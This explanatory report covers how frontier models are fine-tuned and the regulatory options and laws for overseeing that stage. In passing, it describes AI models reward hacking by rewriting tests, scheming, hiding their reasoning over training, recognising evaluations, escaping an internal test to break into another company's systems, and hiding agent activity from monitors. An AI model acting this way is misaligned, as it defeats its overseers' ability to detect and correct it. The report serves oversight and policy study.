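# Government oversight of frontier AI models during fine-tuning

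## How frontier models are fine-tuned and what fine-tuning changes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build these models in two stages. First, in pre-training, the developer trains a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The resulting base model is fluent and full of information but awkward to use. Then, in fine-tuning, the developer trains the base model further until it answers questions, writes working software and refuses certain requests. Much of the behavior customers see in the finished product, including refusals, comes from fine-tuning.

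Lawmakers have tended to focus on pre-training rather than fine-tuning. Caputo (2025) pointed out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that nearly every major law or draft on frontier AI assumed that the scale of pre-training was the main driver of capability. People disagree about whether governments should now step in at the fine-tuning stage. Some would inspect models during fine-tuning, others would set rules for the behaviour that developers train into them, and a third group would leave the process alone and test only the finished model.

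The industry usually calls everything a developer does after pre-training "post-training", and "fine-tuning stage" means the same thing. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) traces the word to OpenAI, which first used it prominently in public when it released GPT-4 in 2023.

### From base model to release

Frontier developers publish little about how they turn a base model into a product. Olmo 3, a smaller open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is much better documented. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured the computation used at each stage of its development. Olmo 3's larger reasoning version, Olmo 3 32B Think, is well short of the frontier, but the order of its training steps is a fair guide to how the bigger companies work.

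The first step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer gathers prompts with good answers and trains the model to imitate those answers. The training operation is the same as in pre-training, but it uses far less data, chosen far more carefully. People write some of the examples and other models generate the rest. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour) to generate and filter data for this step and the two after it. The step produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one moment of its training, along with logs of how the training error fell. Contractors see the examples they write, but the full mixture normally stays inside the company.

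Next comes training on preferences. A person, or another AI model, looks at two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the recipe that OpenAI made standard in 2022 with a model called InstructGPT, the developer uses many such comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score *r*. The usual formula turns a difference in scores into a probability that the judge prefers answer A to answer B:

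P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. The developer then trains the main model to produce answers that score well. Olmo 3's developer instead used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model on the pairs themselves and needs no reward model. Paid raters see the pairs and the instructions for judging them, but they rarely see the reward model or learn how their votes were used.

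The third step is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as a maths problem with a known solution or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. One common method compares each attempt's score with the group's average. If two attempts out of eight succeed and each success earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25 (many versions then rescale these numbers). If all eight succeed, every difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that task, which helps explain why the Olmo team discarded problems that its model already solved too often.

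This step uses tasks, scoring rules and task environments, which are simulated workplaces, such as a code repository or a web browser, where the model can act. Developers buy much of this material from outside suppliers. Scale AI, a data contractor that serves Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, now works mostly on reinforcement learning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). 许, in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, a Chinese-language account of a conversation among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a five-figure price for a single high-quality software task and puts the leading labs' data budgets for the year above $10 billion. Suppliers therefore know a lot about the tasks they sell, but developers normally don't share how the model behaved on them.

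The record of that behaviour is very large. Olmo 3's attempts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Lambert shows a Microsoft AI chart that covers a million attempts from one day of a training run, and the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns. Nobody reads that many transcripts, so anyone who wants to know what happened in training has to sample them or use another model to analyse them.

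Reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score without doing what the developer intended, also arises during reinforcement learning. For example, a model trained to make a program pass its tests can repair the program or rewrite the tests so that they always pass. If the scoring rule cannot distinguish between the two, training reinforces rewriting the tests as readily as repairing the program, and the score curve looks normal either way. The transcripts would reveal the problem, and a close look at the scoring rule might too. Reward hacking can also occur on tasks without a checkable answer, because developers rely on language models to grade them and the model being trained can learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, even if it isn't what the developer intended.

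Safety training applies the methods already described to harmful requests paired with refusals, comparisons that favour the harmless answer, and testers' attempts to persuade the model to comply. Developers can mix it with other training instead of running it as a separate step. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a single reinforcement learning stage that trains models like Anthropic's to solve science problems and write code, and also to be honest and harmless. Developers may set out their targets in a model specification, a written statement of how the model is meant to behave. Interconnects' *A post-training approach to AI regulation with Model Specs* describes OpenAI's published specification as a list of principles and examples, some covering behaviour that current models might not reliably show. Outsiders can read a published specification,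 but developers usually keep internal the training data meant to put it into effect and the refusal rates measured during training.

Developers can also produce a helpful-only version of the model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They use it to test what the model can do. If the ordinary version refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, testers still don't know whether it is able to.

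In the last stage, the developer measures what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold (its trained refusals, and the filters and monitors around it), then releases the model with a report of the results. Outside testers, including government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, have usually become involved around this point. These checks may be repeated, since developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

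Developers also choose among checkpoints. The small academic project *Budget Internalization* (2026) tested its model every 10 training steps and kept the checkpoint that scored highest. The latest checkpoint is not always the best. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trained a model to carry out research tasks, training for more than roughly one full pass through the data could lower the scores. Developers also do many runs that don't produce the final model. In each of Olmo 3's post-training stages, development work (trial runs, failed runs and comparisons of settings) took more than 91% of the computing.

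Fine-tuning at the frontier no longer always follows a single sequence of steps. Lambert describes a 2026 recipe in which the developer trains several specialist models, each in its own field with its own supervised and reinforcement learning steps, and then trains one final model to learn from all of them. The Chinese company Xiaomi introduced the recipe, and Lambert lists DeepSeek V4 and the latest GPT models among the models built this way. Such a model has several teacher models, each with its own checkpoints and logs.

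### Adding skills, drawing them out, suppressing them

Much of the argument over oversight turns on what all this training does to the base model. It can do three different things.

Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning can teach a model a new skill. Suppose a base model cannot operate an unfamiliar booking system, however many times it tries and however long it reasons. After training on thousands of scored attempts in a copy of the system, it can book a flight. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* claims more generally that additional reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of extra thinking time would have allowed before.

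Fine-tuning can draw out a skill the model already has. A base model asked for the capital of Portugal may respond with four more quiz questions, because questions often come in lists in the text it was trained on. Further training on examples of questions followed by answers gets it to reply "Lisbon", a fact it had already learned.

Fine-tuning can also suppress a skill without removing it. For example, a base model trained on a lot of chemistry text can produce the recipe for a poison. Safety training makes the model refuse, but the recipe may still be in the weights (the numbers that make up the model), where a cleverly worded request or a short round of further training can retrieve it.

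An inspector who examined only the base model would miss a skill that reinforcement learning added later, while one who only chats with the finished product may miss a skill that safety training has suppressed. How much each risk matters depends on how common each effect is, and the evidence on this has changed.

In early 2025, it was generally accepted that fine-tuning "merely modulates" a model's general abilities in most cases, according to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They added that people often thought, for this reason, that fine-tuning needed no immediate oversight, though they themselves wanted heavy fine-tuning to count towards legal thresholds. They cited two studies of models' internal workings, from 2023 and 2024. One concluded that "fine-tuning rarely alters the underlying model capabilities", and the other that it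 enhances mechanisms already present. These findings support the idea that a skill suppressed by fine-tuning remains in the model. They are weaker evidence about the skills fine-tuning adds today, because both studies came before developers began large-scale reinforcement learning.

Newer figures from the companies seem at first to point the other way. They use pre-training loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen and by definition excludes the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares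 Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a report on Kaplan's post. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower, at 137. The test set-ups varied between models, so a three-point gap may mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to dismiss.

These scores cannot settle whether the training added skills or drew out existing ones, because either would be expected to raise them. A more direct check is to give a model many tries at each problem before and after reinforcement learning. If the model could already solve a problem once in sixteen tries, and training only made it reliable, the share of problems solved at least once in sixteen tries will hardly change. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found roughly this pattern for the larger models in its experiments, with the share nearly flat and in some cases slightly falling. The same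 study found that reinforcement learning could not make up for a weak base model. But its experiments were tiny in scale (one model had only 20 million parameters, while Olmo 3 32B has 32 billion), so they are weak evidence about frontier models. All three effects are real, but their proportions in a current frontier model are not publicly known.

### How large the stage has become

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that, until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more computing in pre-training than in post-training. Developers then learned to use reinforcement learning effectively at scale by training models to reason at length before answering. In Epoch AI's round-number illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new methods to reach the same performance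 with $20 million and $2 million, respectively. Developers therefore shifted spending toward post-training.

SemiAnalysis figures reproduced by Lambert show how the combined computing power of OpenAI and Anthropic, including what they use to serve customers, was divided in the period that followed. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, the share for pre-training fell from 67% to 7%, and the share for post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%. Pre-training therefore went from using about thirteen times as much computing power as post-training to about an eighth as much. The figures for the later quarters are estimates by an outside firm. They are also not directly comparable with Epoch AI's ratio, which covers the final training run of a single model.

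Other evidence points in the same direction, but the size of the share varies. For Olmo 3 32B Think, preference training and reinforcement learning took about 97,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 8% of the final run. The base took another 1.12 million, a figure that already includes supervised fine-tuning. The same calculation for the sister model without long reasoning gives less than 1%, even including a further round of supervised fine-tuning. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog and not a strong source, reports that the coding-tool company Cursor disclosed using more computing for Composer 1.5's reinforcement learning than for its base model's pre-training. Fine-tuning is no longer a negligible share of computing for reasoning models, though the exact share at any one frontier company is not public.

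The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing matches only loosely, since the index sped up in April 2024, some months before the turn to reasoning models that September. Writing for SemiAnalysis in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) are more definite and attribute the major recent gains to more reinforcement learning.

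Pre-training is still improving. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that on OpenAI's own figures, pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Even if pre-training gets a smaller share of the training budget, it can still produce a much better base model when the total budget is much larger.

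### Fine-tuning by others

A model is sometimes fine-tuned by people outside the company that developed it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train it further. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the data but never receives the weights.

This later work can be cheap. *Glasseek* (2026) turned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, into a web research agent with about 240 GPU-hours of supervised fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning, taking around 63 hours of machine time. *DEEPRUBRIC* cost about $1,700 in all, against more than $30,000 for an earlier system of similar quality. Lambert warns that complete post-training at frontier standard is moving out of reach of all but the richest groups, so the gap in scale between the two activities is growing. Both still use the same basic methods, and a downstream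 developer can add skills, bring out ones the model already has, or remove the refusals that the original company trained in. The debate over government oversight is mainly about fine-tuning by the original developer, when governments have only a few large companies to deal with and no one else has the model yet.

### What an outsider can be given

How much an assessor can learn at any point depends on the access that the developer grants. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, much as a customer does. This access is weaker if the developer leaves the safeguards on, and stronger if it switches the filters off or supplies the helpful-only version. A 2024 forum commentary on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* inferred from Anthropic's silence that the UK institute had received only the shallowest access. It contrasted this with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testing groups turn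 its safety filters down or off. The commentary raised the concern that users, with more time and better techniques, would later find dangerous abilities that the official testers had missed.

White-box access lets an assessor examine a model's weights and its internal activity as it produces an answer. The assessor can look for signs of a skill or an intention that the output does not show, and can train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability comes back.

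Both kinds of access can apply to one finished model or to a series of checkpoints. Neither includes the records of how the model was trained, such as the training data, scoring rules, task environments and transcripts of attempts. A developer has to hand those over separately or let someone in to read them. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, would see some or all of these records as the developer produces them. Anthropic's December 2026 proposal for pacing AI development moves toward this arrangement by giving independent evaluators access to the labs' internal processes, according to Radar Digital.

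## What government oversight of fine-tuning could involve

While a developer fine-tunes a model, a government could require only a notice that the work has begun, demand access to models and records, or even order the company to stop. Most laws and proposals draw on seven measures, which differ in how much they intrude on the company's work.

### From a notice to an order to stop

The least intrusive option is to require developers to tell the regulator that they have begun fine-tuning a model, and perhaps how much computing they expect to use and when they hope to release the result. The regulator would not learn what the model can do, but twelve weeks' notice before release, for example, would give it time to line up testers and question the company. It could fine a company that failed to give notice, or order it to do so, but it would have no grounds for interfering with the model. The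 law would also have to define which fine-tuning runs require notice, because developers start many that never lead to a product.

Governments could go further by requiring reports, in which the developer describes its training methods, the kinds of data it used and the results of its own tests, either on a schedule or at release. The regulator can work out from a good report which risks the developer looked for and which it ignored. For example, if the report gives a refusal rate but no results for a helpful-only version, the regulator can demand the missing results. It can also penalise false statements. But it still depends on the developer's account, which may be wrong even if the developer is honest.

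With access to checkpoints and helpful-only versions, the regulator can run its own tests. For example, it can get a working copy of the model from the fifth week of training, or a secure connection to one, and compare it with the copy from the fourth week. The comparison can show roughly when a skill appeared and whether safety training later hid it. The cause is harder to find, since a hacking score might jump because of new training tasks, a change to the scoring rule or more training. The regulator can order another checkpoint or fewer restrictions on its testing, but it can't do much else unless the law gives it further powers after a bad result.

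The explanation for an odd result is often in the logs and task environments. Inspectors who can read the tasks, scoring rules and transcripts have a chance of catching reward hacking. They can order the company to keep records it would otherwise delete, to explain unusual results, or to hand over the full set of records from which a sample was taken. Such inspection involves trade secrets, since developers spend heavily on task environments and don't want rivals to see them.

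A regulator can also set the timetable for testing. A rule might require the same biology and hacking tests at the end of supervised fine-tuning, each time the computing used for reinforcement learning doubles, and before staff start using the model. The regulator can then compare results across companies and track changes within each training run. If a company skips a test or does it badly, the regulator can order the company to run it properly. It matters who decides when tests happen, because a company that sets its own schedule can test at points where it expects no surprises.

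Binding standards change what the company may do, as well as what it must disclose. A standard can govern the process (keep every reinforcement learning transcript for two years) or the result (refuse at least 99% of requests for help with nerve agents), and Chinese standards for generative AI already include targets for results. The regulator receives evidence of compliance and can order the company to fix a breach before continuing, but it learns little about risks the standard doesn't cover.

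The power to halt training or internal use is the most intrusive measure. The regulator could order a pause, make the company go back to an earlier checkpoint, or forbid staff to use a model that is still in training. Internal use matters because a company can use a checkpoint to write code or run experiments well before the public sees it, so a rule that applies only at release would not prevent earlier harm inside the company. To use this power well, the regulator would need more information than notices provide, or it would be guessing when to intervene. Without the power to give orders, even a regulator with full access could only object when a run went wrong.

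### The same twelve weeks under three regimes

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. It is an illustration, and all its numbers are fictional.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model over twelve weeks and saves a checkpoint every week. On a test of 200 hacking tasks, the helpful-only version solves 40 (20%) in week 2, 104 (52%) in week 7 and 116 (58%) at release. The version customers get solves only 6 (3%) at release because it refuses most of the tasks. The model also learns to cheat in training by rewriting the tests that its programs must pass. Reviewers find cheating in 10 of 1,000 sampled transcripts in week 2 and in 120 of 1,000 in week 7. The developer repairs the scoring rule in week 8, and by week 12 reviewers find cheating in 20 of 1,000.

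Under the reporting regime, the developer sends a notice when fine-tuning starts and a report at release. Under the inspection regime, officials can test any checkpoint and read transcripts but can't order changes. Under the approval regime, the developer and the regulator agree in advance on forecasts of the model's test scores. The developer then reports its results against those forecasts and needs consent before release, but officials don't read transcripts.

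| | Reporting | Inspection | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 2 | A notice with the planned release date and no test results | The checkpoint (20%) and the transcripts (1% cheating) | A score of 20%, inside the forecast range of 15–25%, so training continues |
| Week 7 | Nothing new | A score of 52% and 12% cheating; officials can question the developer about both | A score of 52%, above the forecast range of 30–40%; the regulator can demand a new forecast, tighter security or a pause |
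| Release | A report giving 3% for the customer version, and 58% for the helpful-only version only if the rules ask for it | Both scores, the series of checkpoints and the fall in cheating from 12% to 2% | Both scores, and a decision to allow, restrict or refuse the release |

The reporting regulator may end up with only one figure, 3%, which is accurate but from which it can learn almost nothing about what the model could do for someone who got round its refusals. In week 7 the inspectors know more than anyone else outside the company, but they can only ask the developer to act. The approval regulator can pause the run that week, but it may never have heard about the cheating.

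The fall in cheating may mean that the repair worked, or that the model now cheats in ways that reviewers don't recognise. Inspectors who know about the repair can investigate which is true, but the other two regulators have no reason to ask.

Sampling also limits what inspectors can find. With 1,000 transcripts, the 12% figure is accurate to within about two percentage points at 95% confidence. But if the model did something alarming in only one of every 10,000 attempts, the sample would have just under a 10% chance (1 − 0.9999^1000) of including even one case.

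### An approval regime in detail

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes an approval regime in detail. The regime draws mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft, with a hypothetical agency, the Federal AI Administration, as the regulator. It covers any model that a company plans to train with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), counting both pre-training and fine-tuning. Each model goes through five phases, and the company needs the agency's approval before moving from one phase to the next.

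In the first phase, the company reports how much computing it plans to use, which filters out smaller projects. It must then obtain a Training Authorization. The application describes the model's design, its training data, its safety measures and the security of the data centres. It also includes a timeline of the computing planned for pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any other technique. The company also predicts how the model will score at various checkpoints, with a tolerance range around each prediction.

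During training, the company tests the checkpoints and the agency compares the results with the company's forecasts. If a result falls outside the forecast range, the company must revise its forecasts, and if the new ones point to a much more capable model, it must also tighten security. A board of officials and outside experts can pause the run, for example if a model matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and the company expects it to improve substantially from there. Meanwhile, the company and the agency write a list of requirements for release and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets them. The company submits both documents with the final model at the next gate.

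Then the company runs the experiments. The agency has white-box access and repeats a sample of them, ideally without telling the company which ones. If the results satisfy the agency, it issues a deployment card listing the conditions under which the company may use the model. Any other deployment is illegal, including secret use inside the company. Inspections, further tests and incident reports continue after release, and the agency can suspend or revoke the certificate.

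Companies have a reason to forecast honestly, because predicting too high means paying for security they don't need and predicting too low risks a pause. Supervision of fine-tuning relies mostly on these forecasts, since the design treats pre-training and fine-tuning as a single training phase with no gate between them. Combining them was reasonable in 2024, when pre-training took the vast majority of the computing, but it fits today's reasoning models less well.

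The forecasting method is also dated. It relies heavily on scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from the computing and data used to train it, and pre-training loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. A company could still forecast from experience with its earlier models, but for a new kind of reinforcement learning, a realistic tolerance range might be so wide that almost no result would fall outside it. *Certified Safe* allows wide ranges for novel models and expects the company to adjust them as training proceeds. An extra gate before large-scale reinforcement learning would be a natural amendment.

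If a model fails a requirement, more fine-tuning might fix it, but the company would then have to repeat a large sample of the tests it had already done. *Certified Safe* therefore advises against avoidable changes of this kind and expects some companies to accept narrower permitted uses instead. The rules are looser after release. A company that fine-tunes its model to fix a newly found weakness notifies the agency and keeps the product running while some of the tests are repeated.

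A government could also adopt the scheme in stages, starting with approval before release and adding approval before training later.

### What EU law already contains

The European Union's AI Act contains several of the seven measures, but it is uncertain how far they apply to a model that is still being fine-tuned. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those "with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them and to assess and mitigate the risks arising from "the development" of a model, which on any ordinary reading includes fine-tuning, as well as from its release and use.

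The Act's definition of a general-purpose model suggests the opposite. Article 3(63) excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The privacy professionals' association IAPP, in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. If that is right, a developer's duties for a new model begin at release, although the risk assessment it must then produce would have to cover how it trained the model.

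A frontier company that uses an unfinished model internally might already owe the AI Act's full duties. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model also counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk.

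In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that adds detail to the Act. Regulators will presume that signatories who follow the code comply with the Act, which the Georgetown research centre CSET calls a strong incentive to sign. The part on the most advanced models, available online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" at trigger points throughout the model's life. Signatories may define these points by time, training compute or "development stages", among other things. They also promise to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable.

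The code provides for tests during fine-tuning and something like a stopping rule, but the company picks the trigger points, writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives each signatory's plan before its test results. The plan is a safety framework that explains the signatory's trigger points. The signatory must finalise it at least two weeks before release and send it to the office within five business days. The test results come in a Model Report, due by the day of release, though the office can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report. The Model Report outlines the training method and data, sets out the model specification and gives all the test results relevant to the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs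 and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples come from tests rather than training, they would not show the model cheating during reinforcement learning.

The code also refers to fine-tuning directly. A company must update its Model Report if the model's abilities change materially, "such as through further post-training". If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the update before customers get the new version. Outside evaluators are also to have free access to the version "with the fewest safety mitigations", such as a helpful-only model, but this commitment is part of monitoring models already on the market.

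Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, either to investigate systemic risks or to check a company's compliance when the company's documents are not enough. The Commission can demand access to the model for these evaluations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, allows this access to include the model's weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". Employee-level access could include old checkpoints and training logs, although the regulation mentions neither, and officials may ask only for access appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging so that the company can't see which tests officials run.

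The Commission's power to give orders is narrower. Under Article 93, it can request that a company comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the July regulation, it can also act urgently, before opening formal proceedings, to keep a model off the market if there appears to be a breach of the Act. Neither provision mentions stopping a training run. The urgent power suggests that the Commission can act on a model before release, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading of Article 3(63). The safest conclusion is that the AI Office can examine how a company fine-tuned a model that is already on the market, but a company could contest a demand to inspect an unreleased model during training.

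The duties began on 2 August 2025. Under the timetable in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025), the AI Office has been able to enforce them only since August 2026 for models released after the duties began, and older models follow in August 2027. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A separate rule, based on one third of the original model's training compute, helps determine when a downstream developer takes on its own duties.

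### US federal and state law

The US federal government briefly required companies to report on training in progress. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required them to tell the government about "ongoing or planned activities related to training, developing, or producing" the most powerful models, and to share the results of safety tests. This wording could cover fine-tuning, though it didn't mention it. But the main threshold for reporting was 10^26 operations, and according to *Certified Safe*, no model had passed it by the summer of 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so there is little evidence of how the requirement worked in practice.

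The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and counts towards it the computing for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". A company therefore can't avoid the law by keeping its base model just below the threshold and then adding a great deal of reinforcement learning. The law covers a developer from the moment it starts training such a model, but does not require the developer to tell the state that it has started.

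The state gets the most information when a model is released. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. In effect, these developers decide how much further fine-tuning triggers disclosure.

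Two other duties can apply before release. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A twelve-week fine-tuning run could start and finish between two summaries. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm, but one could occur during fine-tuning. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Ordinary reward hacking would not meet that description. Employees who work on such risks can also report to the state attorney general, and the law forbids the company from retaliating.

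SB 53 gives California no power to enter a company, demand a checkpoint or halt a training run. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. A company that promised in its framework to test every weekly checkpoint would therefore be legally required to do so, but it could avoid the requirement by promising less.

Supporters and critics differ over whether California's SB 53 is enough. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify their claims. It calls the law a critical first step whose main purpose is to generate evidence for later policy. California has few ways to verify claims about fine-tuning before a model is released, other than penalties for false statements and protection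 for whistleblowers. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation says it wants agencies to have the authority to set and enforce minimum safety standards.

The group preferred New York's RAISE Act, which, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have required companies to keep reasonable safeguards and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53, so the earlier ban on risky releases is a poor guide to the final rules. Illinois followed with SB 315. Singer and colleagues describe the New York and Illinois laws as similar to SB 53 and inspired by it, which suggests that these states, too, will learn about fine-tuning mostly from what companies disclose. Bills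 before Congress in late 2026, including the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would give the federal government powers over unreleased models that California lacks.

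## The case for inspecting models while they are being fine-tuned

Supporters of inspection during fine-tuning start by arguing that outside testing has come too late. Until recently, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its public release, after the developer had trained it and often put it to work internally. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who build them, gives three reasons why testing at that point is not enough in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

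### Why a test at release may come too late

Some of the worst dangers can arise before release, when developers use their models internally, often with fewer restrictions than they place on the public version. A misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, might start running on the company's computers without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. A test at release would come too late to prevent such harms. It would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which unreleased OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's systems.

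Other risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. Suppose two companies use identical models, but one checks its AI agents' logs every hour and the other every month. The first company is safer, but a tester who has only the model cannot detect the difference. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw at Anthropic that made it possible to hide an agent's activity from the company's monitors by changing one setting. An outsider without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would have had trouble finding it.

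The third reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. In May, Apollo Research (2026) warned that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and behave differently in use. More tests of the same kind might not help, because the model could recognise those too.

Apollo concludes that outside evaluators need employee-level access, and need it earlier. But not all three reasons support inspecting models during fine-tuning. If internal use were the only problem, a test just before staff started using the model might be enough. An inspector can check a company's procedures at any time by reading logs and interviewing staff. The case for inspecting fine-tuning rests mostly on concealment, and it holds only if hidden dangers are easier to find during training than afterwards.

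Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for this premise in the case of scheming, which means covertly pursuing unintended goals while hiding one's intentions or abilities. To pass a final inspection, a scheming model would have to judge well when to misbehave, so that it did nothing alarming while its developers had effective oversight. Its reasoning would also have to be too obscure for them to predict its behavior in other circumstances.

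A model might acquire both properties gradually. Early in reinforcement learning, it might write in its reasoning that it is cooperating only to avoid further changes to its goals. After more training, it might behave the same way but omit the thought or phrase it innocently. An inspector could then read the original thought in a checkpoint from the fourth week but would find nothing in the finished model.

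Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, but thinks it likely. It argues that even a plausible chance justifies making inspections during training routine. That is a reasonable argument for measures that take little effort, such as testing a few checkpoints, but a weaker one for handing over a company's most valuable training data. Apollo also accepts that scheming could be undetectable at every stage, in which case inspecting the training would not help.

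Developers already examine their own training runs, but Apollo argues that they mainly look for faults that would make the product worse. A model that schemes competently may cause no such faults. Even a developer that searched carefully and found nothing would have trouble convincing others, because its evidence would be secret records. An outsider could read the records and publish only the conclusion. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it plans to carry out these assessments itself, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government tester, has made a similar case. AISI favours testing at intervals throughout a model's life, including whenever a model still in training outperforms the best earlier models on general tests.

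### What evaluators inside a company would do

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed their companies to hosting embedded evaluators. In a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Charnock and colleagues worked through seven questions that have to be settled in such an arrangement. They assume that companies take part voluntarily.

GovAI recommends that evaluators examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions limit those agents, and whether its models remain aligned throughout their lives. Work on fine-tuning falls under alignment. Evaluators would test intermediate checkpoints, read the developer's own results for each one, and try to cheat in a random sample of reinforcement learning environments. One warning sign would be a worrying tendency that rose during training and then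 fell sharply, since the model might only have learned to hide it. A broader review of training practices, including the design of task environments and the integrity of the training data, would require closer work with the teams that build the model, and GovAI lists it as a possible extension rather than part of the minimum.

GovAI wants evaluators to use the company's systems, talk to its staff and read its documents, with the same access as senior alignment researchers or employees who assess similar risks. Evaluators can then check each source against the others. For example, the company may report that 99% of agent activity is monitored, while an engineer knows of exceptions that nobody wrote down. Evaluators can run test activity through the system to see whether the monitors detect it. If they ask for more information, the company should either provide it or give them a specific reason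 for refusing.

An assessment could last for a fixed period, run until the evaluators had answered their questions, or continue indefinitely. GovAI prefers a continuous presence because companies change their models and safeguards so often that findings soon go out of date. Continuous inspection has precedents in other industries, such as nuclear power, where the US regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant. AI companies have much less experience with it. The first trial, at Anthropic in March 2026, involved one evaluator for three weeks.

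When evaluators can't have continuous access, a company that chooses the dates of their visits can invite them when it expects good results, and a fixed schedule gives the company time to prepare. Surprise visits reduce both problems, but they are hard to arrange when evaluators need vetting, supervision and company laptops, and they might force the company to pause a large training run. As an interim measure, GovAI recommends regular reviews, with extra ones after serious incidents or major changes.

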